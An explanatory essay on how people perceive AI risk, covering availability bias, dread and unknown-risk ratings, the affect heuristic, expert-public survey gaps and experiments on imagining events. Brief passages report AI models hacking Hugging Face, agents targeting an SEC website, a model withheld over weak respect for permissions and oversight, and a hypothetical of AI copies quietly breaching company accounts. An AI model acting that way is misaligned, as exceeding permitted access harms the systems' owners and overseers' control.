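# The psychology of human responses to advanced AI

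## Why judgments of AI risk are a subject for psychology

The psychology of human responses to advanced AI is the study of how people judge the dangers of artificial intelligence and act on those judgments. Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people at many tasks, and the stronger systems that may follow today's. Most of the psychological research predates these systems. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people how dangerous they find nuclear power, surgery or floods, and have compared the answers with death records where records exist. Researchers have also run experiments on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing intentions or feelings to things that are not human. Both kinds of research are useful now because officials, executives and voters are deciding what AI may do, based partly on what they believe about its dangers.

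By December 2026, a large share of the world's adults have used AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference in September that 1.2 billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Earlier in the year, the company said its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. Current systems can write and rewrite software, operate computers and pursue an assigned goal for long periods while the user does something else. The agents OpenAI launched at the conference each have a virtual computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 other applications, according to *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026), a report by the Israeli news outlet Arutz Sheva. OpenAI also held back a stronger model in September because internal tests had raised concerns about how well it respected permissions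 and human oversight.

### Danger, perceived danger and behaviour

A leader who asks about "the risk from AI" may be asking how dangerous advanced AI is, how dangerous people think it is, or what people will do about it. Psychologists call the second of these perceived risk, and because it is a fact about people, a survey can measure it. The first is about machines and the people who build and misuse them, so answering it takes engineering and security testing rather than a survey of the public.

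The danger an AI system poses, people's opinion of that danger and their behavior toward the system can differ widely, as a hypothetical hospital shows. In the lobby, a talking robot with a face greets visitors, and it has hurt nobody in three years. On the wards, a program with no face or voice recommends drug doses. The pharmacists audit it and find that one recommendation in 2,000 would seriously harm the patient. The hospital writes 1,000 prescriptions a day, so the program makes about one harmful recommendation every two days. When management asks the staff which system worries them more, most name the robot. After management circulates the audit, nearly everyone rates the dosing program as more dangerous. But the nurses still approve its doses unchecked, because a check takes four minutes and the ward is full.

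Perceived risk changed a great deal, but behaviour and the danger to patients stayed the same throughout. A director who looked only at the second survey would conclude that the warning had worked.

Risk researchers have long separated the last two questions. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) first asked what makes people protect themselves against severe losses from a rare hazard, and then asked what shapes their perception of risks from technology.

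### Judging by what comes to mind

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that quickly gives a good approximate answer in many cases. A bias, in this sense, is the systematic error that the same shortcut produces in other cases, and has nothing to do with prejudice. It pushes many people's answers in the same direction, unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out across a crowd.

The shortcut that matters most for unfamiliar dangers is the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is usually sensible, because people recall common things more easily than rare ones, but it can mislead them when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall. People don't need to actually recall examples, because they can rely on a sense of how easy it would be,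 and that sense is fairly accurate. In one study, 28 people had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates were strongly correlated (0.93) with the numbers people actually produced.

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place. A typical text, for example, contains twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K, but words that begin with K come to mind more easily. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. Offering money for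 accuracy in another version of the experiment made no difference.

But they deliberately chose the five letters from the only eight consonants that occur more often in third place than in first. For most consonants, someone who trusts ease of recall will get the answer right. So the experiment shows that the shortcut can mislead most people in the same direction, but not how often it does so in ordinary life.

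In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) applied the idea to causes of death instead of letters. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 106 pairs drawn from a list of 41 causes of death. They asked which cause in each pair killed more people in the United States, and how many times more. Participants could generally pick the deadlier cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members chose stroke. Most of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

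In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students to estimate yearly death tolls directly. The table shows some of the answers from 39 students who were told, as a reference point, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the effect of extreme answers.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
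|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 |

The students made two separate errors. They overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and they also rated dramatic causes above undramatic ones of similar frequency. Homicide shows both errors, because the students underestimated it, as they did nearly every common cause, but their estimate was still about twice what their general pattern of error would predict. Their estimate for diabetes was about a third of what that pattern would predict. They also ranked homicide above suicide, although suicide was more common.

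Newspapers plausibly explain part of the error. The local daily that the researchers surveyed reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides and gave them 15 times the space. But Lichtenstein and colleagues could not say how much of the error came from skewed information and how much from memory, since people may remember a murder better than a case of diabetes even when the news is balanced. This matters for correcting public opinion, because better information would fix only the errors that come from skewed information.

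Warning people about the bias did not correct it. The researchers gave a new group 19 pairs that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with those participants' average answers, and asked for better ones. They also explained to some of the group how publicity and vividness distort such judgments. People who received the explanation improved on the earlier answer 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for those who did not.

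Students and civic volunteers in one Oregon town in the 1970s are a narrow sample, so I wouldn't assume the exact ratios hold for anyone else.

### A catastrophe without precedent

Somebody could look up the right answers in both experiments, but nobody can look up the probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because none has happened. At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems so unusual that the past is no guide, people try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. They judge the event next to impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if a compelling one does. For example, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that a film about a malfunction that starts a nuclear war makes viewers think such a war more likely. They offered this as something many readers would have noticed in themselves and gave no data,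 though other psychologists later ran experiments on whether imagining an event affects how likely people judge it to be.

People judging the risk of AI can recall plenty of films and some real but limited incidents. According to Engadget, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that its agents had targeted a website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A regular chatbot user can also recall hundreds of conversations in which nothing bad happened.

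The same heuristic that may lead people to exaggerate the danger of AI, because films about it are so vivid, can also lead them to underestimate it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 chapter by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the earliest attempts to apply this research to threats to humanity as a whole. The chapter draws on studies of flood plains, where residents treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about, and many refused flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. After dams and levees stopped the small floods, people took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky inferred that experience of small hazards limits how large a danger people take seriously, and that they may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced it.

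So one person may hear about the Hugging Face break-in and think of the opening scene of a film, while another thinks of it as the usual size of an AI accident. Both are judging by what comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman hoped that knowing which heuristic a person had used would reveal whether the resulting judgment was too high or too low. That hope was reasonable for causes of death, because newspaper coverage gave a fair idea of which way people would err. With advanced AI, vivid stories raise estimates of risk while the uneventful past lowers them, and the theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected, but did not show, that the biases they had measured might be even larger for hazards without good statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste. Yudkowsky noted that no experiments yet dealt specifically with the psychology of existential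 risks (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future), so his chapter extrapolated from research on floods, diseases and word puzzles.

Specialists' judgments are also subject to psychological influences. Yudkowsky admitted that he once saw a 90 percent chance that artificial intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and that he could not say afterwards where the numbers had come from.

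Even a proven bias would leave the first of the three questions open. Yudkowsky gave this warning near the end of the chapter, using the example of an asteroid strike. A critic may call a novel about a strike gloomy, or a symptom of its author's fear of technology, and may be right about the author, but finding out how likely a strike is still requires studying astronomy and the record of past impacts. Similarly, if a minister fears AI only because of a film seen at the age of twelve, that fear deserves little weight as evidence, but its origin is no reason to think AI is safe. A colleague's lack of imagination is likewise no reason to think AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky advised dealing with an opponent's factual errors first, and being most suspicious of one's own skill at finding biases in unwelcome arguments.

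### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychologists study these judgments with several methods, which suit different questions. When people rate many hazards on many scales, researchers can see which qualities go with high perceived risk. One is dread, the sense that a hazard is catastrophic and out of control, but the ratings alone can't establish that dread causes the judgment. Establishing causes requires an experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different messages or imagine different events. However, experiments usually measure what people say a few minutes later, and the effect may be gone by the following week. A good opinion poll can estimate how many people in a country hold a view when an interviewer asks about it, but may still be a poor guide to how they vote or whether they check a machine's work. Case studies of real accidents and alarms record what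 publics, firms and governments did, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the alarm. Only forecasting tests compare judgments with what later happened, which brings them closest to the question of how dangerous AI is. But researchers can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, so they could never score a correct forecast of human extinction.

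## Ratings of hazards and what makes a risk feel dreadful

Psychologists began asking people to rate hazards partly in reply to an engineer, Chauncey Starr. In 1969, Starr tried to estimate how much risk society tolerates from accident and economic statistics. He assumed that long trial and error had brought risks and benefits into an acceptable balance. He inferred that, for equal benefits, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly what they thought.

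### From ratings to a map

Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters rated the overall risk of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, pesticides, antibiotics and bicycles. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. They also rated the items on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread.

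The researchers then averaged the answers, which left nine numbers for each hazard. The scales overlap a good deal, since people who call a hazard voluntary also tend to call it controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, uses that overlap to replace many scales with a few underlying scores. With two factors and standardised ratings, the model is:

rating of hazard h on scale s = a(s) × D(h) + b(s) × U(h) + error

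D(h) and U(h) are the hazard's positions on the two factors. The weights a(s) and b(s), called loadings, measure how closely each scale follows each factor. The calculation finds the values that best reproduce the correlations among the scales. Researchers then name the factors themselves by looking at which scales have large loadings.

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) popularized a map of 81 hazards based on ratings of 18 characteristics. Its main factor, which Slovic called dread, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and a feeling of dread. The other, unknown risk, covered hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier laypeople judged it to be and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Unknown risk was a much weaker predictor of both.

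Nuclear power and cars are far apart on this map. The League members put nuclear power at or near the bad end of almost every scale. They saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, and non-nuclear electricity as much more familiar and less catastrophic. Driving is also familiar, drivers feel in control, and crashes usually kill a few people at a time. Slovic reported that League members and students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while 15 specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first.

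The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year. Laypeople also counted things such as possible catastrophes and threats to future generations, so their ratings of "risk" differed even from their own estimates of yearly deaths. Those estimates were somewhat like the technical ones, as Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (1986), although Lichtenstein and colleagues showed that people do misjudge causes of death.

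Whether that is a mistake depends on the hazard. Yearly deaths summarize the danger of driving well, because the next year will probably resemble the last, but they are a poor summary when most of the danger lies in a rare disaster. They would be nearly useless for a catastrophe from advanced AI, which has no past deaths to count. A high dread score doesn't measure how likely such a catastrophe is, only that people find it imaginable and frightening.

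Unknown risk seems to matter more after an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities, and to rate how strongly they would take it as a warning of similar or worse accidents. These ratings correlated 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.58 with dread, and a combination of the two predicted them closely (0.92). An accident with few victims can therefore seem ominous if the technology behind it is both frightening and poorly understood. These accidents were imaginary, though, and alarm after a real accident also depends on governments and the press.

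### Liking a technology and judging it safe

The affect heuristic is a shortcut in which people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. They tend to rate a technology they like as both useful and safe, and one they dislike as useless and dangerous. Actual risks and benefits need not be related this way. Among the technologies a society keeps, the more dangerous ones might even be more useful, because people have little reason to put up with something that is both dangerous and useless.

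Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of various hazards, and some students had to answer under time pressure. The inverse relation between risk and benefit was stronger in that group, as expected if a quick feeling produces both ratings.

In another experiment, students read passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage described either the benefits or the risks as high or low, and gave no information about the other. Students who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, and those who read that the risk was low tended to see more benefit. This may be ordinary inference, since readers might assume that engineers take more care over a valuable technology. The time-pressure result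 is harder to explain that way, though people can also apply a familiar assumption quickly.

This well-known pattern is also weak in some data. Across the 30 items in *How safe is safe enough*, perceived risk and perceived benefit had little systematic relation. Work by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983), described by Slovic and colleagues, may help explain why. Tiemann and Tiemann sorted people by how they rated a set of hazards, and found "polarised" people, who saw beneficial things as safe, and others who rated some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Averaging the ratings of the two groups could hide both patterns.

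People who see more value in AI tend to see less risk in it, but the relation is moderate at best when the questions are general. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) asked 291 people, recruited online from many countries, three questions about AI's risks to society and three about its value. The two sets of answers correlated at −0.31, so people's views of AI's value only slightly predicted their views of its risk. When asked about specific applications, participants rated medical ones, such as assisted surgery, as the riskiest, which surprised the researchers.

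### Where AI lands among digital threats

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) compared perceptions of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video) with those of six older online hazards. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in the IT sector. The workers rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on overall risk, five items about dread and four about unknown risk.

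| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored by far the highest for unknown risk, but it ranked in the middle for dread, below three other hazards, and second from last for overall risk. Carbone and colleagues placed it in the high-dread, high-unknown corner of their map, where nuclear power sits on Slovic's. Its dread score was only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so the resemblance to nuclear power is weak.

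Workers who rated AI higher on dread also tended to rate it riskier overall (a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards). Their unknown-risk ratings, which reflect how unfamiliar AI seemed to them, had almost no relation to overall risk (−0.05). This agrees with the older finding that perceived risk depends mainly on dread.

AI scored low overall partly because it was compared with malware, phishing and the two kinds of theft. Those are attacks, while generative AI is a tool that many of these workers presumably found useful. Browsing and social media are fairer comparisons, and AI falls between them. The study's definition also covered only systems that generate content, so the ratings don't show how the same workers would judge an agent that operates a computer unsupervised.

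### Experts and the public on 71 scenarios

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from supporting people in their tasks to destroying humanity, so that people could rate specific outcomes rather than the vague idea of "AI". The participants were 1,100 German adults and 119 academics working on AI, mostly in Germany. Each person saw 15 randomly chosen statements and rated how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. A later version appeared in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

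The table shows average ratings for some of the statements, on a scale from −100 (low risk, or useless) to +100 (high risk, or useful).

| Within ten years, AI ... | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Benefit, public | Benefit, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flies aeroplanes autonomously | 37 | −13 | 14 | 49 |
| drives cars independently | 36 | −11 | 22 | 55 |
| decides on medical treatments | 46 | 13 | 6 | 55 |
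| prefers certain groups of people | 38 | 62 | −21 | −48 |
| knows everything about me | 61 | 74 | −22 | 9 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 | −27 | −62 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 | −29 | −76 |
| Average of all 71 | 35 | 19 | −5 | 15 |

On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. The gap was widest for an AI that helps people have better relationships, which the public rated as risky and useless and the experts as safe and useful. It was also wide where AI takes over a job that someone's life depends on, such as flying a plane or choosing a treatment. But the experts were more worried than the public about discrimination, surveillance and crime. Each person rated only 15 statements, so each expert figure comes from about 25 experts, and small differences between rows mean little.

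Some of the public's answers are odd. Respondents rated an AI that destroys humanity as less risky than one that knows everything about them. Perhaps they thought the first was less likely, although a separate question covered likelihood. They also rated an AI that makes valuable works of art as less useful than one that destroys humanity (−38 against −29), which is unlikely to be anyone's considered opinion. Brauner and colleagues intended the quick single ratings to capture people's feelings about each statement, and that is probably the right way to read them.

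To compare how each group weighs risks against benefits, Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicted a person's overall verdict on AI from their average ratings of risk and benefit. For the public, the coefficient was 0.70 for benefit and −0.36 for risk, so benefit counted about twice as much. For experts, the coefficients were 0.62 and −0.20, so benefit counted about three times as much. The two groups gave benefit similar weight, but the public gave more weight to risk.

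This might mean that people add up the pros and cons to reach a verdict. According to the affect heuristic, a person instead starts with a general feeling about AI, and their ratings of risk, benefit and overall value all follow from it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would produce the same correlations. The public's answers do look as if they came from a single feeling. People who saw more risk tended to see much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and risk and benefit together accounted for 82 percent of the variation in their ratings of AI's overall value. Among the experts, the correlation between risk and benefit was roughly half as strong, and the two ratings accounted for 55 percent of the variation. Experts may separate the questions better because they know more about the systems. Still, the weights describe how the answers go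 together and shouldn't be taken as a measure of how people reason.

The groups also differed in more than expertise. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and more than three quarters were men, whereas the public sample had a median age of 51 and slightly more women than men. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by emailing authors, and 11 of the 119 claimed only a basic knowledge of AI. Academics who choose to work on AI probably liked it before they became experts. Some of the gap would likely remain even if the public knew everything the experts know.

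### How far the two factors hold

The map depends on the scales grouping in the same way for every hazard, but they don't always. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, analysed Americans' ratings of four hazards, COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each, on nine standard scales. For all four, catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread grouped together, and being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists formed a second group. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four.

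That is a small set of hazards, all from public health, so it can't show how often the structure breaks down elsewhere. But it does raise a problem for the Italian figures, because control and voluntariness made up two of the five items in that dread score. A third item measured how many people the hazard exposes, and Slovic and colleagues noted that exposure had formed a factor of its own in several earlier studies. AI could get a middling dread score because people find it moderately terrifying, or because they find it hard to avoid and very widespread but not terrifying at all. A government would need to respond differently in each case. A right to opt out might satisfy people who feel that AI has been forced on them, but it would do nothing for people who fear a catastrophe. Carbone and colleagues reported that the two-factor model fitted their data acceptably, but they published only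 the combined scores, so readers can't tell which items produced the 4.39.

The map of hazards also depends on which scales researchers choose. In an experiment described by Slovic and colleagues, Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were instead of asking them to rate each hazard's characteristics. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different. Johnson and Tversky suspected that such resemblances influence how people respond to new risks, and that people judge nuclear power more harshly because it seems similar to nuclear war. If they were right, people's responses to AI depend a great deal on whether they think of it as a kind of software, worker or weapon, which a rating scale for novelty or control would not measure.

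### Averages and individuals

Nearly all of the classic results come from averages. Researchers who find that dreaded hazards seem riskier have usually averaged everyone's answers for each hazard and then compared the hazards. It doesn't follow that a person who dreads nuclear power more than a neighbour does will also think it riskier.

Slovic and colleagues tested whether the theory applied to individuals, using 95 laypeople's ratings of 30 hazards. For each hazard, they correlated people's ratings of its risk with their other ratings of it. Perceived risk correlated 0.43 on average with the wish to reduce the risk, whereas the correlation had been 0.81 when they compared hazards instead of people. Dread correlated at least 0.20 with perceived risk for only 13 of the 30 hazards, and the correlation for catastrophic potential averaged 0.11. Characteristics such as voluntariness were almost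 unrelated to perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues called these results "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

Low numbers can have innocent explanations. Averaging across people reduces the effect of careless answers, which remains in one person's data. And if everybody gives a hazard the same rating on a scale, that scale can't explain why they disagree about the hazard. Gardner and colleagues addressed the second problem in 1982 by seeking out 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Slovic and colleagues reported that many of the usual relations then reappeared when individuals were compared.

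The Italian correlation of 0.47 between dread and the perceived risk of AI also compares individuals, and it is high by these standards, but it leaves nearly four fifths of the variation unexplained. Some of the correlation may also be circular, since asking whether a risk is "terrifying" is similar to asking whether it is large.

Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers they studied into four profiles, ranging from experienced people who took digital threats seriously and felt they understood them to people who found the threats both frightening and obscure. The largest differences in behaviour did not follow the level of fear. The group that reported the fewest precautions, such as checking links before clicking, had middling dread scores, and even the least worried group reported taking more. However, the profiles were not well separated. The average separation score was 0.10 on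 a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that people sit on the border between groups.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, also found four groups among 5,255 American adults, based on their answers to nine questions about AI. They labelled 29 percent of the sample "Extreme Alarm" and 43 percent "Concerned Pragmatists", with the rest split between sceptics and the ambivalent. People in the more worried groups also thought speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards were worse problems where they lived. This suggests that part of any rating of AI reflects the rater, who may be inclined to worry about many things. A country's average rating mixes this general worry with opinions about AI itself.

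### What should happen as AI becomes familiar

Ratings of unknown risk may fall less than expected as people use AI every day. Of the four items in the Italian scale, only the one about whether the risk is new or familiar clearly depends on personal experience. The others concern whether the harm comes later, whether workers understand the risk and whether experts do. An accountant who has used a chatbot daily for three years knows well how it tends to behave, but doesn't know how it will affect accountancy in ten years, and may have read that its developers can't fully explain its answers.

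The most experienced of Carbone's four groups, mostly IT staff, gave AI an unknown-risk score of 4.07 and every other hazard less than 3. This is weak evidence, because the group had only 37 members and the researchers formed it partly on the basis of these same ratings. But it suggests that general computer skill does much more to make people feel they understand phishing than to make them feel they understand AI.

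X-rays became familiar and seemed fairly harmless to the League members, but nuclear power was still near the extreme on both novelty and dread in 1978, after two decades of producing electricity. Most people had been X-rayed at a doctor's office and had benefited from it, while few had ever been inside a reactor. AI resembles X-rays in that people encounter it and benefit from it directly, but it resembles nuclear power in the size of the disasters people associate with it.

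If perceived risk depends mainly on dread, growing familiarity with AI should lower people's ratings of its novelty but leave their ratings of its overall risk and their support for regulation roughly steady, unless something also reduces the dread. Small AI accidents should also seem less ominous than they do now, because accidents are most alarming when the technology seems poorly understood. The affect heuristic implies instead that if people find AI pleasant and useful every day, they should come to like it and then judge it less risky, even if they have learned nothing new about its safety.

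Together, these two ideas could explain almost any trend in public worry, so a poll showing that worry had risen or fallen would not test either one. A proper test would follow the same people for several years and track which of their ratings change together. The claim that dread matters most would be weakened if perceived risk fell along with novelty while dread stayed the same, or if dread rose sharply after an accident but people neither judged AI riskier nor wanted stricter rules. The affect heuristic would be weakened if people who grew to like AI still rated it as dangerous as before.

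Such a study would have to name the system people were rating. In April 2025 the Italian workers were rating programs that write text and make pictures. If asked about "AI" today, many of them would also think of agents that can run software on their own, so a change in their answers might only mean that they were rating a different kind of system.

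## Experiments on imagining an event and judging its likelihood

Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, asked tourists in Bergen, Norway, about floods, extreme temperatures and other effects of climate change. The more easily people could imagine an event's consequences, the more probable they thought the event (a correlation of 0.44). Picturing a flood may make it seem more probable, or people who already expect floods may have pictured them more often. Experiments that assign people something to imagine can separate these two explanations.

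### Imagining a victory

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reported two experiments of this kind. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did.

In the other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, a prestigious end-of-season match. According to Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, 63 percent of the students who imagined a good season expected an excellent one, compared with 40 percent of those who imagined a bad season. That summary slightly overstates the effect, because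 imagining made no difference to the season record the students predicted.

Earlier researchers had asked people to explain why an event might happen, so finding causes for it could have made it seem more likely. Carroll had some students explain the event as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it, which suggests that imagining the event was enough to make it seem more likely.

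### A disease that is hard to picture

Election victories and football seasons are easy to imagine. In a 1985 experiment, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues examined what happens when people struggle to imagine an event (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, reprinted as a book chapter in 2012).

Researchers invented a disease called Hyposcenia-B. As Schneier describes the experiment, half the participants read that it caused muscle aches, low energy and frequent headaches. The other half read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Within each half, some people judged how likely they were to catch the disease after only reading the description. The rest first imagined being ill with it for a three-week period and wrote a detailed account of how they would feel, then made the same judgment.

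The type of symptom made no difference among people who only read. Compared with them, people who imagined the aches and headaches thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while people who tried to imagine the disorientation and inflamed liver thought they were less likely to catch it.

This likely happens because people treat the effort of imagining an event as information. Someone who tries and fails to picture three weeks with an inflamed liver will often take the difficulty as a sign that the event is unusual. This inference is usually sensible, for the same reason that the availability heuristic usually works, but here the difficulty came from the wording, since few people know what an inflamed liver feels like. The people who only read the description didn't try to picture the illness, so they didn't experience this difficulty or misinterpret it.

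Memory seems to work in a similar way. People asked to recall many risky things they have done find it harder than people asked to recall a few, and they judge themselves to be at lower risk, even though they have listed more evidence of it. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) gathered 142 papers on experiments in which people listed either a few examples or many. They noted that researchers typically assume the feeling of ease produces the effect, and they examined that assumption.

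Sherman and colleagues describe work in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. But in *Fluency of Consumption Imagery and the Backfire Effects of Imagery Appeals*, Petrova and Cialdini (2005) found that telling people to imagine a product made them like it less if they were poor at forming images or if the advertisement wasn't vivid.

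If this carries over to AI, an official who tells an audience to "imagine losing control of AI" could leave them less worried. Most people can picture a robot with a gun, but fewer can picture thousands of copies of a program quietly gaining access to company accounts, and some may take that difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. This is a guess based on experiments about diseases and consumer products, and a clear account of how the programs breached the accounts might make the event easier to imagine.

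### When imagining makes no difference

At least one repetition has partly reproduced the disease result. Other researchers told undergraduates that similar symptoms belonged either to Hyposcenia-B or to AIDS. Imagining the symptoms again changed how vulnerable students felt to Hyposcenia-B, the invented disease. For AIDS, imagining the symptoms also had an effect, but how easy they were to picture did not, and men and women responded differently. Students presumably already had opinions about AIDS, whereas they had been given almost no other information about Hyposcenia-B.

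Two later experiments found no effect. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, divided 277 people, many of them students, into four groups. The first group imagined sitting in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad and hearing explosions and shooting nearby. The second imagined the same scene as something that could have happened on a past holiday, the third thought about terrorism abroad in general terms, and the fourth did none of these. All four groups then rated the risk of six kinds of terror attack, and their ratings did not differ.

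In the climate experiment, 85 students imagined personal episodes such as driving onto a flooded road, while another 85 thought about how the frequency of floods and extreme temperatures might change. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the personal risk of flooding at 4.75 on average and the second at 4.89, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average ratings for climate change in general were 6.46 and 6.56, already so near the top of the scale that there was little room for an increase.

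Carroll and Sherman both asked about likelihood in the older experiments, but Bø and Wolff asked students to rate how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods, which leaves out the chance of experiencing them. The climate result is therefore evidence against the idea that vividly imagining a hazard makes it seem more serious, but it provides little evidence about whether imagining a hazard makes it seem more likely.

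The terrorism result is harder to dismiss, because the participants did imagine the attack as instructed. Bø and Wolff suggested that terror attacks are already so vivid to people that imagining another adds nothing. If so, imagining an event should affect judgments most when people know little about it, and watching a tenth film about a robot uprising should have less effect than first encountering an unfamiliar kind of AI failure. This explanation fits the result for the invented disease, but it can't be complete, because American students in 1976 were already familiar with the close presidential election.

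### Using imagination to correct a judgment

These findings are useful to safety officials. Welbourne, Hartley and colleagues (2008) rewrote a US government leaflet about skid steer loaders, machines that can crush a careless operator, for their study *Effects of Risk-Focused and Recommendation-Focused Mental Imagery on Occupational Risk Communication*. They gave different versions to 314 state fair visitors who were farmers and had farmed for 22 years on average.

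The standard leaflet described a worker who died after backing a loader over a wall without a seat belt. In the rewritten version, the reader was driving, and a medical examiner pronounced the reader dead at the scene. The researchers also rewrote the safety advice for some farmers, who had to picture themselves fastening the belt and inspecting the machine.

Farmers who imagined the accident rated their own risk of one at 4.35 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for those who read about the worker. The difference was reliable but small, and accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings. Contrary to the prediction, the farmers who imagined the accident agreed slightly less that the leaflet made them think about the dangers (4.14 against 4.31). Reading about their own death may have made some of them defensive.

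Welbourne and colleagues found that imagining the safety measures improved farmers' attitudes to them and raised the share who planned to pass the leaflet on from 88 to 95 percent. Imagining the accident did not improve their attitudes. Someone who wants staff to check an AI system's work might therefore do better to have them picture the check than the disaster. However, the researchers did not find out whether the farmers wore their seat belts afterwards.

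The experiment also complicates the idea that events seem more likely when they are easier to imagine. Being told to imagine the accident did not make it feel easier to picture, but the farmers still felt more at risk. Changing "he" to "you" might have been enough to increase their sense of risk.

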